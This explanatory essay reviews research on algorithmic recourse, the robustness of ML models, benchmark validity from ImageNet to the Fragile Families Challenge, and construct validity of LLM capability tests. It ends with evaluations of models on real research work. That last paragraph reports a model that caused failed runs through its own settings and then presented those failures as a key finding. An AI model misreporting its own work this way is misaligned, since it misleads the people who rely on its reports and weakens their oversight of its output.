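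The paper's example of such a failure is a company that selects programmers by whether they have a degree and are active on GitHub. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and exactly these are active. All applicants with a degree are active, and 55% of them are qualified. The company accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects only inactive applicants without a degree. These rejected applicants then all get a degree. The degree does help, but only about 18% of them become qualified, because the model had rejected people who lack an unobserved quality, autonomy. The model cannot distinguish them from other graduates. When they make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified people among graduates falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects all graduates, including those who never needed advice.

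König and colleagues prove that advice about causes stays valid under either of two further assumptions. The first is that the unobserved influences, such as a person's mood on the day, are drawn again before the second decision. The second is that they stay the same and the application reveals as much about them after the action as before. Many common equations meet this last condition, including linear ones with added noise.

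The experiments used five simulated settings and one based on college grades. In each, a third of the data used to retrain the model came from people who had followed advice. With the college data, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. For ICR, acceptance didn't change in any of the six settings, even though three of them satisfy neither assumption. The researchers made effects easier to change than causes, so the other two methods always recommended gaming. The results show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't measure how often real banks give it.

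The woman should therefore pay off a loan rather than make transfers, provided that debt actually makes people less likely to repay. The bank's model may also change for reasons unrelated to the advice, and accounting for those changes requires a more general account of stability.

### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that it makes no sense to call a model robust without saying what stays stable and under which changes. Their definition has four parts. The target is what should stay stable, such as accuracy. (It is not the target variable.) The modifier is what changes, such as the data that the model receives in use. The domain is the range of interventions on the modifier that matter, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

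d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where d measures the change in T and α is the tolerance.

One of their examples is a model that detects Covid-19 in X-ray images. Suppose that it is right about 940 of 1,000 test images, and that the hospital tolerates a loss of five percentage points. The numbers here are invented:

| Intervention on the data | Type of shift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Within tolerance? |
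|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital buys a newer X-ray machine | Natural | 94% | 91% | Yes |
| A clinic with poor lighting and old machines uses the model | Natural | 94% | 82% | No |
| Someone adds noise that doctors cannot see | Adversarial | 94% | 30% | No |
| High-risk patients avoid the hospital because it uses the model | Performative | 94% | 87% | No |

The model's accuracy is robust to the new machine, but not to a domain that also includes the old ones. With a tolerance of two points, it would not be robust in any of the four cases. The condition covers every intervention in the domain, so one successful kind of noise is enough to show that the model is not robust to attacks.

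The remedy depends on the type of shift. For natural shifts, developers can add altered images to the training data, such as ones with different backgrounds. Defences against attacks tend to work only for some of them and may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. After a performative shift, the hospital can retrain the model, but people may then react to the new one. Freiesleben and Grote mention a loan model that was fair at first but began to set higher interest rates for disadvantaged groups after more privileged customers had learned to game it. So the woman could lose out because of what other applicants do, even if she never follows any advice.

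The definition also covers the work on recourse, where the target is whether the bank still accepts people who took its advice, and the modifier is the share of such people in the data. Philosophers of science usually use "robustness" to mean agreement between models. They trust a result more if several models all share it, such as the link between greenhouse gases and warming in climate models. Machine learning researchers usually test one model on several kinds of data instead.

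Stable accuracy is of little use if it is low. A program that diagnoses Covid by tossing a coin is right half the time in every hospital, so its accuracy is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this problem by asking for robustness only once a model already predicts well under its training conditions. Their formal definition doesn't include this condition, so anyone who uses it to certify a model would have to add it.

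### Foundation models in hospitals

The 94% in the example comes from out-of-sample testing, in which developers test a model on cases they didn't use to build it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that if the test set is large, the model's accuracy on future cases will probably be close to its accuracy on the test. This holds only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases and the developers didn't use the test to choose the model.

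Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) argue in *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability* that this kind of testing is not enough for foundation models in healthcare. Under the conditions of the guarantee, a hospital that tests a foundation model on 1,000 X-ray images learns how well it detects Covid in similar images. If doctors then use the model to summarise patient records or draft letters, the 94% does not measure the quality of the summaries or letters, and no single test set represents everything doctors might ask for. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* similarly contrasts conventional medical systems, which work in narrow, well-defined domains, with foundation models, which can also produce false statements that sound medically plausible.

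Hospitals still need out-of-sample tests, because a model that fails on familiar cases is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones, but they also need to decide which other tests to run. UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* reports on a paper by Patrick Xian, Reza Abbasi-Asl and others. According to the paper's title, robustness tests for biomedical AI models "should tailor to specifications". This fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition, under which testers must specify a domain and a tolerance before calling anything robust.

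### A limit on robustness

Hornischer (2025), who also works at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, takes up Freiesleben and Grote's account in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* and asks how much robustness anyone can demand. In a simple case of his result, the bank accepts an applicant who earns 35,000 euros and rejects an otherwise identical one who earns 30,000. If every acceptance must be robust to a difference of 100 euros, the bank must also accept an applicant who earns 34,900 euros, and therefore one who earns 34,800. After fifty such steps, it must accept the applicant it rejected.

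His main theorem doesn't need such a chain. He calls a behaviour robust on an input if the model also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs, and leaves open what "relevantly similar" means. He then states four principles:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows the behaviour.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy and the model doesn't always show it, then on some input the model robustly doesn't show it.
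- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that the model either shows it or can't easily be tricked into showing it.

Each is plausible, but together they imply that if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on one input similar to a given case, it shows it on all such inputs. Hornischer calls this triviality. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument about knowledge. Let the trustworthy behaviour be accepting an applicant, and suppose the bank could be tricked, so that it rejects some application but accepts a similar one. By the fourth principle, it is trustworthy that the bank accepts or can't be tricked. By the third, there must then be an application for which this fails robustly, meaning that the bank rejects all similar applications and yet can be tricked on each of them. But if it rejects all similar applications, there is none it could be tricked into accepting.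 So the bank can never be tricked, and it robustly rejects everyone it rejects. By the second principle, it also robustly accepts everyone it accepts, so no small change to an application can alter its decision.

This doesn't refute Freiesleben and Grote. They never claim that every trustworthy behaviour is robust, a principle that Hornischer takes from a European Commission expert group. Their main robustness target is accuracy over many cases, with a tolerance. The Covid model can lose three points of accuracy and still be robust, even though some of its predictions change. Hornischer favours a move in this direction. He considers a fixed range of robustness for all inputs too strong and a range that varies between inputs too weak. He sees a probabilistic version as a promising start.

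The theorem matters more when the target is a single prediction, which Freiesleben and Grote also allow. If they set the tolerance to zero and include every small change in the domain, no useful lending model can meet their requirement. The woman wouldn't want it met either, since a bank that never responds to small changes might not respond when she pays off a loan. She can reasonably ask that the decision stay the same under changes that have no bearing on whether she will repay. If "relevantly similar" applications are those that differ only in the number of pets, Hornischer's triviality just means that pets make no difference to the decision, and a bank can ignore pets while still accepting some people and rejecting others.

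## Benchmarks and the capabilities of language models

Researchers mostly judge a model by its score on a benchmark, which consists of a learning problem, a standard dataset, an evaluation metric and a public ranking of models. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, models must recognise handwritten digits, and the best now get about 99.87% of them right. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what conclusions such a score justifies.

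Benchmarks began as a response to overambitious promises in AI research. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. After many disappointments of this kind, the US defence research agency DARPA struggled to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. In the late 1980s, it began to set narrow problems with public data and test the results on data that developers had not seen. Scientists now use benchmarks to support much broader claims, for instance that people's lives are unpredictable or that a language model can reason.

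### From a score to a claim

A benchmark score is an average over the n cases in the evaluation data. Written as an error, it is the empirical error of a model f:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ stands for the features of case i, yᵢ for its correct label, and ℓ for the metric that compares the prediction with the label. A model that misreads 30 of 1,000 digits has an empirical error of 3%. Researchers usually want to know the expected error,

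R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average over the whole population that the cases come from. Nobody can observe it, but the empirical error is a good estimate if the conditions for out-of-sample testing hold. With 1,000 digits, the expected error then probably lies between about 2% and 4%.

Any larger claim needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka express in a schema:

M(F) ∧ A → I.

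M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference. This approach follows the psychometrician Michael Kane, who treats validity as a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. The same scores can therefore support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

Their procedure has four steps. A researcher states the intended inference exactly, lists conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. The narrower claim goes through the same steps again. To make the conditions reusable, Freiesleben and Zezulka divide large claims into five smaller inferences:

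| Inference | What the researcher concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new cases of the same kind | The evaluation data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and the scores are informative about other metrics |
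| Conceptualization | It will do as well on the task in general | The learning problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better on the task | The models are diverse, the dataset is large, and the features include the relevant ones |
| Decision | People should use a rule based on the scores for some purpose | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful systemic effects |

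These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough. For instance, researchers can sometimes reuse evaluation data if they accept wider margins of error. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold.

### Progress on ImageNet

In the ImageNet Challenge, models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer vision researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. That conclusion requires the first three inferences in the table.

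Researchers had used the same images for years and could copy whatever worked on them, so it was doubtful that their models would generalize to new images. Benjamin Recht and colleagues therefore collected new images by the original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on them but kept their ranking. Newer models lost less than older ones, whereas years of adapting to the old images should have made them lose at least as much. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to subtle differences between the two collections.

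The evidence on extrapolation shows the same pattern. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image tasks and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt found that six learning algorithms that had brought gains on ImageNet brought similar gains on a different dataset, ImageNot. But absolute scores drop sharply on new datasets, and even slight corruptions of an image can lower them. In the terms of Freiesleben's theory of robustness, the models' ranking is robust to a change of dataset but their accuracy is not.

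Suppose that two models have errors of 10% and 20% on the old images, and 22% and 33% on new ones. The first model's error has risen by 12 points, but it is still the better model. The absolute score carries over only if the new images are as hard as the old ones, while the ranking can carry over to harder images, as long as the better model's error doesn't rise so much more than the other's that it loses its lead.

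Conceptualization is the most theoretical of the three. ImageNet covers a wide range of things, but its curators added 90 breeds of dog to make the problem harder. They also gave each image a single label, although about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. Allowing models five guesses partly makes up for this but produces some odd results. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, while five sensible guesses about a dog in a street count as an error if none matches the label. When experts listed all the acceptable labels, the gains from one model to the next became smaller, so the size of a model's lead is less certain than the models' ranking.

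Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore restrict the claim to rankings, which they consider enough for tracking engineering progress. A hospital also needs to know how often the best model will be wrong about its own patients.

### When scores are low

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, the absolute scores are more informative than the ranking. Its data come from a study that interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The score was

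1 − (the model's mean squared error) / (the error from always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts no better than the training data's average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Rankings are more reliable than scores only when the models differ enough in performance. When researchers resampled the evaluation data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time. The winning neural network in the 2012 ImageNet Challenge, by contrast, led by about 11 percentage points.

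Some sociologists have asked whether such low scores mean that life outcomes are unpredictable. They can conclude this only if the models are diverse enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the ideal predictor for these features. They must also rule out missing features and a badly defined target variable as causes of the low scores.

The 160 models covered the main approaches of the time, but the dataset has 12,942 features and only 4,242 families, so better models might have needed more data. The survey also appears to have missed important information. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl did better than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other errors came from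 coarse answers and events after the last interview.

Even an ideal predictor would show only how well these features can predict the outcome. A survey that asked about friends and relatives outside the household would have a different ideal predictor, possibly with a lower error. Calling an outcome "inherently unpredictable" is a claim about every feature anyone could measure, and it is hard to see how a single benchmark could establish it.

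The families in the study were also poorer than average, and adolescence is a volatile time. Another study predicted hourly wages for people in their forties with a score of 0.53 on the same metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of individual lives are very likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

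A city that wanted to use a model to choose which teenagers to offer help would also need the decision inference. Officials who wrongly think that lives are unpredictable may miss chances to help, and those who expect too much of a model may send money to the wrong people. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that weighing these risks involves value judgements.

### What a test of reasoning measures

Researchers now also use benchmarks to attribute reasoning, morality or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think) to large language models. These traits are harder to define than hourly wages. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks what would justify such attributions. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the theoretical trait that its designers say it measures.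 He worries that people who hear that a model can reason will expect it to have other traits they expect of a person who reasons well, such as broad knowledge and a good memory.

He compares three accounts of test validity from psychology. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid rise. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than merely behave like someone who reasons. A defender could reply that people should then stop attributing capabilities to models, but he finds this too restrictive because such attributions help people describe and predict what models do. Treating a capability as nothing more than behaviour doesn't meet the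 standard either, because success on one kind of task is only correlated with success on another and doesn't cause it.

The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Kane concerns whether the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a score. It avoids the question of what exists, but Freiesleben objects that it does little to clarify what reasoning is. It also makes validity depend on so many things, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say where validity is established.

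He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines each theoretical trait by its place in a nomological network, a set of stated relations among traits and observations. "Reasoning" then means whatever has the stated relations to memory, to knowledge and to tasks such as completing a sequence. A test is valid if its scores fit these relations.

Borsboom objects that few psychological terms, if any, can be identified unambiguously by their place in such a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to work with simple networks because they can't easily test the same people on many traits, whereas researchers can run the same language model through any number of benchmarks. This makes richer networks practical, but more than one trait could still fit the same network.

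### Looking for concepts inside the model

A defender of the causal account could also look for reasoning inside the model using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify internal parts of a model that produce its behaviour. Freiesleben considers its results too fragmentary for this. His examples of what researchers have found concern Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, all much narrower than reasoning.

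Freiesleben's standard for such findings comes from an earlier paper, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the predictions. For example, an "airplane" unit should respond to airplanes, and the network should be worse at recognising them without it.

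He then examines the popular view that single units of a neural network stand for human concepts. Its best systematic support came from David Bau and colleagues, who compared the region of an image to which a unit responds most strongly with the region that people labelled. They divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover and counted anything above 4% as a match. Even their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the team later removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that most of these units fail the second condition.

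Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human concepts and others that people don't use, such as fine textures, and that they spread them over many units. Been Kim and colleagues searched the activity of a whole layer for a direction that separates images with a concept from images without it. Moving along such a direction can change the network's predictions, and one classifier used the colour red to recognise fire engines.

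This limits what the earlier paper can contribute to the later one. Its evidence is mostly about single units in image classifiers, while many interpretability researchers now look for patterns across units. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers. That result nearly meets both of Freiesleben's conditions, so his doubt about capabilities has to rest on how narrow the findings are. To answer it, researchers would have to find a mechanism that is active in sequences, syllogisms and planning, and show that removing it harms all three but leaves unrelated abilities intact. His three examples date from 2022 to 2025, and a newer result of this kind would weaken his case against the causal account.

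### Reasoning in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Freiesleben wants researchers to design the network before the benchmark. For reasoning, he starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely supported account of human cognitive abilities that has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top level is a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, which explains why people who do well on one capability tend to do well on others.

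Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and combine the scores into a weighted average. If a model solved 90% of the sequences, 80% of the syllogisms and 40% of the planning problems, and the three counted equally, its reasoning score would be 70%. A benchmark with only sequences would give it 90%, because it leaves out much of what reasoning means. Psychologists call this omission "construct underrepresentation".

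Each task benchmark needs its own checks. Its items must represent the task, and two independent benchmarks for the same task should give similar results. If someone uses the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, it should also predict how well the model fills them in. Researchers can't simply reuse a human intelligence test, because its questions may be in the model's training data and the model may have memorised the answers.

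For the last check, researchers score many models and compare the correlations among capabilities with the relations in the network. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence. If it does correlate with emotional intelligence, the benchmark may be measuring something it shouldn't. Freiesleben cites *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, as evidence that many current benchmarks have this fault.

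Correlations among models are harder to interpret than correlations among people. Many language models share training data and designs, and newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. Scores for reasoning and emotional intelligence could therefore rise together even if each test measured what it was meant to measure.

Freiesleben acknowledges that it is a serious assumption that a theory of human cognition carries over to language models. He defends using the human theory because it is mature and well supported, and because it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what users understand by the word. The network may later change, because reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in language models than in humans.

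The two parts of this reply are in tension. If researchers revise the network to fit language models, "reasoning" may no longer mean what users think it means, which was a reason for choosing the human theory. If they keep the network and blame the benchmarks whenever the data don't fit, they may never find out that the theory doesn't apply. Freiesleben says researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but the argument weakens as benchmarks improve.

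### How the two papers fit together

The joint paper adopts the inferential account. Freiesleben ranks this account below the nomological one in his own paper, but he treats the two as complementary. A nomological network gives a capability its meaning, and an inferential argument then shows which conclusions and uses a score supports. Kane himself thought that inferences about theoretical traits typically need a nomological network.

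For language models, Freiesleben and Zezulka add that researchers need a theory of the capability and how it relates to others, and that the evaluation data must represent the observable behaviour that the theory links to the capability. The theory could be a nomological network, a causal model or a theory of mental processes. Freiesleben chooses among these options in his solo paper. The choice matters little for ImageNet, because people broadly agree on what it is to classify an image, but it matters much more for reasoning, where there is no such agreement.

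### Benchmark scores and real work

A recent comparison, not by Freiesleben, shows that a language model can score high on benchmarks and still fall short at real work. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two that top the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

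A top ranking on the index therefore doesn't support the claim that a model can do the work of Epoch's staff, though the index may still predict other things well. The results also come from a single organisation's work, so a law firm would need its own extrapolation inference before relying on them.

Scores on real work are also easy to misread, as an earlier round had shown. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models of October met 65% of the criteria for human work. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures, which its own settings had caused, as a key finding about the models' capabilities.
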